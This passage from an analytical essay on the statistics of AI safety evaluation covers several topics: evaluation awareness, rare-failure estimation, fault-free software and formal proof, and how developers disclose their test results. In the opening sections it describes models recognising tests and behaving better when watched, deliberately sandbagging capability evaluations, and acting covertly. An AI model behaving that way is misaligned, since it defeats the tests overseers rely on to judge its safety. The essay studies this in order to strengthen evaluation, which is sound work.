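A positive control can mislead if the real model behaves well only because it has noticed the test. There is now plenty of evidence that models can recognize tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use, and the leading models did well above chance. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the benchmark asked the models directly, and a model working on a task may not consider whether it is being tested.

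Models sometimes remark, unprompted, that they might be in a test. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of the transcripts from one of Anthropic's evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a formal assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

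It is less clear how much this changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises studies with mixed results. In one, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another, on open models that reason before they answer, similar changes had at most a small effect on the answers. In a third, the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. Models that talk about being tested often behave more safely, but this is only a correlation, and models may recognise tests without saying so.

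Training can make test results even harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at recognising the test.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Imagine a model that always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that recognises a share d of the prompts. Its failure rate in the test is then only (1 − d) times its rate in real use, so the upper limit has to be divided by (1 − d):

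| Share of test prompts recognised | 95% limit after 520 clean prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57% |
| 9% | 0.63% |
| 90% | 5.7% |
| All | no limit |

Nobody knows how often models recognise a test without saying so. If they always said so, a rate like that of Claude Opus 4.7 would hardly matter. The prompts most likely to expose a serious fault may also look the most like tests, but the table assumes that a model recognises dangerous and harmless prompts as tests equally often.

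A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test of it. Researchers call this sandbagging, and Kaur cites work by van der Weij and colleagues showing that language models can do it. Sandbagging is a particular problem for capability evaluations, because a developer arguing that a model could not cause harm hopes to see a low score. Kaur also points out that if a model follows a single policy of behaving well whenever it suspects a test, thousands of prompts may reveal little beyond that policy. Repeating the test does not help, and a positive control helps only if it also tries to hide its fault.

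### Getting more from each trial

Skilled red-teamers may reasonably object that anyone who wanted to find a dangerous fault would hire a few experts and let them adapt, rather than send 100,000 fixed prompts. Kaur agrees, and shows how much evidence such a campaign could provide. If experts would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, a campaign that fails to break the model is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If the worrying failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence.

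A high attack success rate is not enough to make a red team's failure to break a model convincing. The team must also break acceptable models much less often than unsafe ones. In an invented example, a failed campaign by a team that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones would multiply the odds that a model is acceptable by 9. If the team instead broke 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign would multiply those odds by only 1.5, and five independent failed campaigns would multiply them by about 7.6. A developer cannot know which kind of team it has hired without measuring the team's success rates on suitable controls.

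Another approach is to use more information than whether each reply failed. Angell and colleagues make a rare failure common, then correct for having done so. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, and collect replies from this unsafe version. They then weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model would have been to give it:

estimated rate = average of [P(reply | original) / P(reply | unsafe version)] × h

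Here h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. If half of the unsafe version's replies were harmful, and the original model was 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's estimated rate would be 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated rates of about this size with 500 replies. If 500 ordinary replies contained no failure, the upper limit on the rate would be 0.6%, about 60 times higher.

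The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer has this access, but most outsiders don't. Angell and colleagues tested the method on small open models and single questions, and checked it against 10,000 ordinary replies, which are too few to confirm the lowest estimates. The unsafe version must also be able to produce the same kinds of harmful reply as the original. If it rarely produces one of those kinds, the estimate may be far too low.

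Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures in much larger samples than they test. They measure each prompt's chance of producing a harmful reply, even if no harmful reply has yet appeared, and look at how the highest chance grows with the number of prompts. They found that it often follows a regular curve:

−log(highest chance among n prompts) ≈ c × n^(−k)

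They estimate the constants c and k from the test prompts with the highest chances of failure. For example, suppose the highest chance is 0.1% among 100 prompts and 1% among 1,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts then multiplies the logarithm of the highest chance by two thirds, so the formula predicts about 4.6% among 10,000 prompts and 13% among 100,000. A developer who had seen no failures in a small test would have good reason to expect some later.

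When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest chance of a harmful output among 90,000 prompts, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all their misuse settings, the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. That accuracy is useful for a risk that the 900 prompts did not measure directly, but a developer may still be unable to tell whether a risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Most of the experiments also measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any harmful reply.

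Both methods can estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting failures, but both still need prompts that resemble real use. Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to what the model does. Angell and colleagues also forecast risk on unseen prompts, with good results, but they randomly split rewordings of the same 309 questions between the prompts used to make the forecast and the unseen ones, so most questions probably had versions in both. Neither study tested what happens when users ask something new.

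## When an unrestricted claim can be justified: proof, exhaustive checking and probable perfection

The people who certify an airliner's software have good reason to think it is safe, even though nobody can test it for long enough to show that. They rely on an unrestricted claim, that the software probably contains no critical fault at all. Aviation is therefore the best counterexample to a general distrust of completeness claims.

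### What testing cannot show about an airliner

American rules permit a catastrophic failure only if it is so unlikely that nobody expects one during the service life of all aircraft of one type. Regulators often interpret this as about one failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this demand is not extravagant, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many systems that could cause one.

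Littlewood and Strigini also work out what a clean test is worth to someone with no prior belief about the system. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only one chance in a million of another billion. To have an even chance of a billion clean hours, the testers must first run the system for a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby convert this to about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. (The rule of three would require three times as long, because it asks for 95% confidence.)

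In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli set a stricter target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. They calculate that testers would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure, or about 114,000 years if they tested ten copies at once.

### A probability that there is no fault

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a system "possibly perfect" if it is simple enough, and engineers have analysed it thoroughly enough, that it may contain no critical fault. A perfect system in this sense will never fail critically, however long people use it. It can still depart from its detailed requirements in harmless ways, such as having a misspelt menu.

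A claim that a system is perfect is unrestricted because it covers every situation the system will ever meet. Littlewood and Rushby give perfection a probability, such as 90%, rather than simply asserting it, and they expect assessors to revise that probability as evidence arrives.

This probability can support long-run predictions that a bound on the failure rate cannot. Any failure rate above zero, however small, leads to a failure eventually if the system runs for long enough. A rate of exactly zero never does. Rushby writes the chance of surviving n demands as

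P(perfect) + P(faulty) × (1 − q)ⁿ

where q is the chance that a faulty system fails on one demand. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not depend on n. The table compares a system that fails once per 100,000 demands with one that has a 90% chance of being perfect:

| Demands | Chance of no failure at a rate of 1 in 100,000 | Chance of no failure if 90% likely to be perfect |
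|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | at least 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% | at least 90% |
| 1,000,000 | under 0.01% | at least 90% |

Possible perfection is also useful when a second system backs up the first. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has a complex computerised shutdown system, with about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired one. Nobody thought the complex system could plausibly be free of faults, so its assessors required only that it fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands.

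The failure rates of two systems can't simply be multiplied, because a situation that defeats one is more likely to defeat the other. If the complex system and the simple system each failed once in 1,000 demands, they could fail together more often than once in a million. Suppose instead that the simple system has a 10% chance of being imperfect. Even if an imperfect one failed every time the complex one did, the chance of both failing on a given demand would be at most 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Rushby show that this multiplication is legitimate, because whether the simple system is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. They add that assessors who are unsure of both numbers must be careful, because their doubts about the two may be linked.

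### What failure-free running adds

A 90% chance of perfection would not satisfy most passengers. Rushby notes that if regulators certified ten aircraft types on that basis, they should expect one to contain a critical fault. Regulators also need some evidence that an aircraft with such a fault would rarely fail.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, provide a way to combine the two kinds of evidence, known as conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose that engineers are 90% confident that a system is perfect, and it then meets 1,000 demands without failing. The chance that it will survive another 1,000 is

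[0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)²⁰⁰⁰] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰]

Nobody knows q, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that gives the worst prediction. If a faulty version failed once in 100 demands, it would almost certainly have failed already, so the system is very probably perfect. If it failed once in 100,000, it would probably survive the next 1,000 demands anyway. The worst value is in between, at about 1 in 1,400, and gives the system a 97.4% chance of survival. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the chance is no lower if the engineers spread their belief over many values of q.

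The same calculation for other starting beliefs and periods gives these results, with Littlewood and Strigini's formula in the first column of figures for comparison:

| Future demands, compared with past ones | No prior belief | 50% likely to be perfect | 90% likely to be perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as many | 91% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| As many | 50% | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| Ten times as many | 9% | 59.6% | 92.7% |
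| No limit | 0% | 50% | 90% |

Strigini and Povyakalo warn that an assessor who treats every failure rate as equally likely for a faulty system is being much less cautious than it seems. This assumption implies that a faulty system would fail on about half of its demands, so a short run without failures would seem to rule out nearly every fault.

Test flights alone still provide too little evidence for the whole service life of an aircraft type. Rushby supposes 1,000 test flights, compared with 100 million or more flights by all aircraft of the type. But at the start, regulators need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. A clean record on those early passenger flights then supports a prediction for the next six months.

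A single critical failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because engineers do respond to such a failure by withdrawing the product or showing that something else was the cause. Because one failure is enough, the claim is also much easier to refute than "we have identified all severe risks".

The weak point is the 90%, which could be based on the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no view of a development method, and sees it succeed n times out of n, should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would give 90%. But the eight earlier products may have had faults that never showed in long use, and the ninth may differ from them in an important way. Strigini and Povyakalo concede that good evidence about how well development methods work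 is not widely available.

Rushby thinks this model is the first plausible statistical explanation of why aircraft certification works, but it explains a success that was already known. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposed testing the theory by experiment. Until somebody does, the good record of airliners is a reason to trust the confidence of aircraft engineers, but not that of a developer in another industry who also claims 90% confidence.

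### What a proof covers

Sometimes people can do better than a probability based on past products. A tester can try all 16 settings of four on-off switches, but 64 switches have about 18 billion billion settings, which would take a computer almost 600 years to check at a billion per second. Formal verification replaces individual checks with a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified for every input. For example, an attempt to prove that the earlier bill-splitting program never crashes would fail at its last line, where the program can divide by zero.

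A proof is complete only relative to a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program should do, and to assumptions about everything around the program. Rushby divides the belief that a system will do what its customer wants into four claims:

1. The requirements match what the customer wants.
2. The assumptions describe the world correctly.
3. The specification meets the requirements, given the assumptions.
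4. The program meets the specification, given the assumptions.

Proof can establish the fourth claim, and the third if the requirements are written formally. It cannot establish that the requirements or assumptions are right. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious airliner incident had been traced to faulty software, though some had been traced to faulty software requirements. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 were later examples of faulty requirements. The software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor, largely as its designers had specified.

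### Where verified systems have failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems that came with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and has to keep them consistent when messages go missing or a server crashes. The team found 16 bugs:

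| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Specification | 2 | A check on a client program could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving program crashed, another tool reported success |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

The protocols are the rules by which the servers agree with one another, and they are hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs in mature systems without proofs, so the proofs had worked where they applied. The bugs in the verified systems were in the assumptions, mostly in a few hundred lines of code where verified and unverified parts met. These systems were research prototypes, so a commercial product might have had fewer such bugs.

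The specification bug most relevant to safety cases concerns repeated requests. A server should carry out each request only once, even if the network delivers it twice. The specification of the system IronFleet left out this requirement, although the program met it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug. But anyone who relied on the words "formally verified" and built a payment system on the altered version might have charged customers twice.

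Fonseca and colleagues then wrote a tool that serves as a positive control for a specification. It breaks a program in small ways and reports which broken versions still pass verification.

The evidence on compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a machine, is similar. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) reported more than 325 bugs after three years of random testing, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. But six years of computer time did not lead them to any wrong code from an early 2011 version of CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. Other researchers later found a bug in a verified part of CompCert that an incomplete specification had let through, and another that depended on a false axiom.

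The seL4 operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs may do, has the longest record. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a departure from the specification in the kernel's 10,000 lines of verified code since the proof was completed in 2009. Over the same period, the project has found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This is the project's own account, but it includes defects as well as successes.

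The project also publishes its assumptions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume that about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code in one version and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct, and that the hardware works as described. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing leaks, where an attacker learns something from how long an operation takes. On whether the kernel has zero bugs, seL4's *What the Proof Implies* says "Yes, of course, and no, of course not." The published list of assumptions is a good model for a bounded claim because a sceptic can see exactly where to look.

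### Cheaper proofs and guaranteed safe AI

In 2026 AI made machine-checked proof much easier to produce. Anthropic completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can now automate the hardest parts of software verification. Galois sells verification work, but the progress in mathematics supports the argument.

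Even when proofs are easier to produce, developers still need to check what the proofs do not cover. In April 2026 kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attack on a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program. According to the summary in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program itself but exposed two bugs outside the part the proofs covered, including one in the software that Lean programs need in order to run.

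The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny bogus proof that Lean marked as correct because of a bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers have since written a fix. The bug doesn't refute Anthropic's proof, but it is a good reason to run important proofs through a second, independent checker, as seL4's prover allows.

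Hardly anyone will read 13 million lines, and nobody has to if the checker works and the theorem means what people think it means. Fermat's theorem fits in one sentence: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Nobody has written a comparable sentence for "the model never gives a harmful reply". A developer could ask an AI to write the specification as well as the proof, but that specification might be impossible to fail, like the client check.

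In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI. Developers would write a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings (the world model) and a statement of which effects are acceptable (the safety specification). A verifier would then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee could be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm is impossible.

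A sound proof would have a major advantage over testing because it would also cover a model's behaviour outside tests. A model could not pass by behaving well only when it recognises a test.

Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model or specification. The underlying problem, which Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993, is that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. A bridge designer can allow for errors in the description by making the bridge stronger than necessary, but software rarely has an equivalent margin. A proof that a chatbot will not help anyone make a weapon would need a world model that predicts what people could do with the chatbot's answers. If that prediction were wrong, the conclusion could be false even if the proof contained no errors.

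The objection is much weaker for narrow tasks in which engineers can define harm in measurable terms. Engineers can also prove properties of the software around a model without understanding the model. The security proofs for the seL4 kernel show that a program cannot change data it has no permission to change, whatever the program does, so they would also apply to an AI model running on the kernel. The proofs still assume that someone has set the permissions correctly, so a verified kernel would have enforced the misconfiguration that let Anthropic's models onto the internet.

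Developers could also back up an AI model with a possibly perfect system. Suppose an AI model controls an insulin pump, and a simple circuit caps the hourly dose. If the model orders a dangerous overdose on 1 in 1,000 occasions, and there is a 10% chance that the circuit has a fault, the chance that the patient receives an overdose on any given occasion is at most 1 in 10,000. The cap does not protect against too little insulin, and a doctor still has to choose the right limit. But engineers can specify a maximum dose and check a simple circuit against it. A chatbot's filter has to judge what a reply means and what someone might do with it. People have already got past Anthropic's classifiers, which attempt this, so the probability that those versions were perfect is zero.

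## What AI developers disclose about the limits of their testing

Developers publish a lot about their tests, but readers often can't tell how many trials a result is based on. Kaur reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025, from the GPT-4 technical report to the system card for Claude Opus 4. Only one result in them included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none of the documents let readers judge how independent the trials were. Kaur adds that developers routinely build models with a known dangerous ability, which could serve as positive controls, but almost never report how often their tests detect that ability.

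Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it includes nothing from 2026. Readers can learn more from Anthropic's 2026 documents, partly because outsiders have examined several of them closely.

### Numbers without a threshold

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic had people use it on two scientific tasks, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Each task had 16 participants, and 13 in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second threshold for biological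 risk.

Anthropic gives the sample sizes for the exercise and admits some limits. Teams had problems with the product and its tools that were not necessarily the model's fault, so the exercise may have understated what the model can do. But Anthropic does not say what result would have crossed the threshold, which Mowshowitz asks for even though he agrees with its decision. Without that, readers can't tell how close the model came, because it was close if a feasibility score of 4 would have been enough but far off if it would have taken a 9.

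The same card reports that the model recognised a test in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator examined each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity, rather than relying on what the model wrote. A judge counted a transcript only if the model seemed to treat the situation as a test in a way that affected a real choice.

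That is a more useful measure than counting remarks about being tested, but cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's choices changed. If the model always behaved well in those 43% of cases, any upper limit on its failure rate would be about 1.75 times higher, by the earlier calculation for recognised tests. If the model behaved worse because it was aware of the test, the audit overstated the problem.

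### "None of the participants"

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Models had reached the top scores on most of Anthropic's tests for this, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools. Anthropic reported: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

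METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how Anthropic got this result. Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, so METR proposed a more accurate sentence, saying that one participant did not answer directly and that, after follow-up, the other fifteen put the chance below 50%.

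"Below 50%" was also the lowest answer on the form. Someone who thought the chance was 40% and someone who thought it was one in a million would have ticked the same box. Fifteen such answers only weakly support a claim that the risk of catastrophe is "very low". METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%.

The survey's design may also have led staff to give lower estimates of the model's abilities. Its heading described it as one of Anthropic's main inputs for "ruling out" the threshold or not, and its key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so employees who had underestimated the model would not have had the same chance to reconsider. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

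Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Progress could speed up dangerously without full automation, for example if models ran every experiment while people chose the direction of research. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, such as biology. METR thinks this is probably right but wants an explicit argument for it. Both gaps are missing side-claims, like those reviewers found in DeepMind's scheming case.

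Anthropic planned a correction in response. METR published a second version of its review, assuming that Anthropic will make the missing answer clear. It dropped that criticism but kept its objections to the reasoning.

### Statements that needed narrowing

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about the model Claude Mythos Preview, stated some claims too broadly when it appeared on 7 April. Three days later, the company clarified that certain passages concerned only risks from failures like those it had already seen in this model, "not all future alignment risks", and that red-teamers had tested one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Both corrections turned something close to a completeness claim into a bounded one. They are easy to find because Anthropic listed them in a changelog on the second page, but anyone who read only the first version would have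 had the wrong impression.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported the company's findings and said they reflected its "current understanding". When a fourth incident turned up, the original statement was incomplete but not false. Anthropic later explained that it had come across the missing transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR. The wider search that followed also found the four known incidents again, which makes it a positive control, but only a partial one. All four came from tests built by the same outside company, and an incident of another kind might be harder to detect. Anthropic also stated that its assessment left out an incident that the British government's AI Security Institute had reported from its own testing.

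A more serious omission involved filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025 but did not run them on conversations with its contractors until April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company also retroactively raised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk, though to no higher than "low". Thousands of hours of red-teaming could not have revealed the gap, because red-teamers attack filters that are switched on. Developers who report a filter's success rate therefore also need to state where the filter runs.

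A safety claim that relies on comparison with an earlier assessment is only as reliable as that assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, states that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties" and that the company had rated the alignment risk of Fable 5 as very low. Three weeks later, the Risk Report raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The new rating also covers an unreleased model, so it does not prove the July judgement wrong, but a reader of the Opus 5 card would need to know about the change to interpret "no new".

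The risk labels are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 at first gave the alignment risk as "low" in its summary, which the company later corrected to "very low". Readers who see only the labels cannot tell how large that correction was.

### What outside reviewers concluded

METR has now reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In these three, it agreed with the conclusion each time but had reservations about the reasoning or the evidence:

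| Published in 2026 | Risk reviewed | Anthropic's conclusion, which METR accepted | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | The alignment tests may have missed some behaviours |
| May | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Very low | The report's evidence was inadequate |
| November | Automated research by models up to 15 July | Low | The models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

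In the March review, METR (2026) noted some minor misaligned behaviours that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there were others. It would also have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report alone. It was persuaded by its own evaluations and by the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research.

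METR was right to use all the evidence it had, but a model's clean record in public use cannot justify its release, because that record does not exist until after the release. A developer that relied on the record to justify releasing its next model would be assuming that the new model resembles the old one.

METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the point at which the company's own policy should have triggered an early warning. A developer can therefore judge the risk correctly and still misjudge whether its models have crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Mythos 5.2, citing a METR estimate that AI had made Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast.

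The value of these reviews also depends on what the reviewers may publish. For the misalignment review of October 2026, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions. The terms had improved by November, when Anthropic could redact only non-public information and METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether that affected the findings.

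Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted some outside scrutiny when they took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which looked at the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This is helpful because readers learn whether the redacted information matters without seeing it.

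Another possible check is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it when the report came out.

### What the frameworks promised

Safety frameworks offer the closest comparison between companies, because each has to explain how the developer decides which risks to examine. In 2025 Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, compared the frameworks of five developers. They wrote it for a series at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably be catastrophic, but the views are their own. Four of the frameworks worded this part as follows:

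| Framework | Wording | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "a compelling case" that no unexamined threat model "represents a substantial amount of risk" | Completeness |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | warning signs for any catastrophe "we could reasonably envision" | Reasonable foresight |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm | Reasonable foresight |
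| Meta, February 2025 | "We have identified the key capabilities" that an attacker would need | Completeness, for a given scenario |

Collman and colleagues argue that none of these approaches deals properly with risks nobody thought of. In their view, developers list identified risks when they should estimate the total risk, including the chance that a test misses a dangerous ability. OpenAI promised to search for "unknown-unknowns", but Collman and colleagues reply that finding new categories of risk as they emerge does not protect anyone before those risks are found.

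They also show how leaving out a few words can make a judgement look like a fact. Anthropic wrote that a set of protections "is appropriate for all of our current models", and they would put "we believe" in front of the whole statement. DeepMind referred to models that "pose risks of severe harm", where they would write "we assess to pose". Most readers understand that a company's assessment is an assessment, but the wording matters more when the rest of the process depends on the judgement. If DeepMind applies safeguards to models that reach a threshold, a model that reaches it without DeepMind noticing gets no safeguards.

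Collman and colleagues' sharpest example concerns Anthropic's promise of a compelling case. Anthropic acknowledged in the same policy that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues call this an obvious counter-example. It is one only if persuasion poses a substantial risk, which they do not show. But Anthropic had taken on the burden of showing that persuasion does not pose such a risk, and it could not do that by saying it did not yet understand persuasion.

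Collman and colleagues' remedy is less convincing than their criticism. They want developers to publish a numerical estimate of total risk and the amount of risk they are willing to accept. Such an estimate could vary enormously with the choice of reference class, as discussed earlier, and a precise-looking figure could mislead readers more than an admission of ignorance. Collman and colleagues answer that critics can at least challenge a published guess. That seems right if the developer also publishes the reasoning behind it.

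Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised these frameworks since. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic answers part of the criticism by arguing separately about known and undetected misalignment. It also admits that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow. But it devotes only about two of the report's 186 pages to the claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, compared with nine to the claim that its models lack strong covert abilities. Length is a poor measure of quality, but the whole argument depends on the threat modelling claim.

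### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety and the like. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also follow a set process to look for other risks, but they don't have to claim that the resulting list is complete.

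The code requires developers to say more about limits. In a report to the EU's AI Office, the developer must justify its decision to go ahead and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer that answers its formal requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

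California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, so the assessments need not cover every possible risk. It does not require developers to disclose sample sizes or list what their tests left out.

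SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. "We have identified all severe risks" would be hard to defend as reasonable without unusual evidence. Anthropic's first report of three incidents would probably be exempt, because Anthropic described a search and said that details might change.

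New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed banned knowingly false or materially misleading statements in a developer's safety documents, as well as misleading omissions. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the act closer to California's law. A ban on omissions would matter because a developer can mislead readers with true statements alone, for instance by reporting a filter's success rate without mentioning the conversations it never checked.

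### What developers gain from saying more or less

Collman and colleagues suspect that competition explains many of the gaps they found, though they admit they can only guess how many are due to competition and how many to honest mistakes. An honest estimate of total risk might frighten investors and encourage regulators to intervene, so a company has good reason not to produce one. This pressure does not always prevent disclosure, since Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing alarming information in August.

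Fear of legal liability could make developers vaguer. A lawyer may prefer "we conducted comprehensive testing" to "we tested one component of the monitoring system", because the first statement is much harder for a critic to check or refute. California's exemption should reduce this fear, because it protects a precise statement that was reasonable when the developer made it, even if it later proves wrong. The exemption does not protect developers from bad publicity, or from customers and investors who sue under other laws.

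Disclosure also attracts criticism. METR could object to the survey's lowest answer only because Anthropic had shared the questions, and Anthropic also told METR about the missing response. A company that had written only "our staff do not believe the model meets the threshold" would have provided weaker evidence but avoided both objections. Customers and regulators who judge developers by the number of published faults will therefore penalise the ones that reveal the most. They should instead ask whether each developer has published enough for anyone to find such faults.

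## What a bounded claim should contain and how it can still mislead

The invented developer originally wrote, "We have identified all severe risks and tested all dangerous behaviours." Suppose it now wants to publish something that readers can check before it releases a new chat model. With invented numbers throughout, the statement might read:

1. System: This statement covers version 3.2 of our chat model, as we will release it on 1 June, with its filters on and no access to the web or other tools.
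2. Use and users: It applies to adults with registered accounts who write to the model in English.
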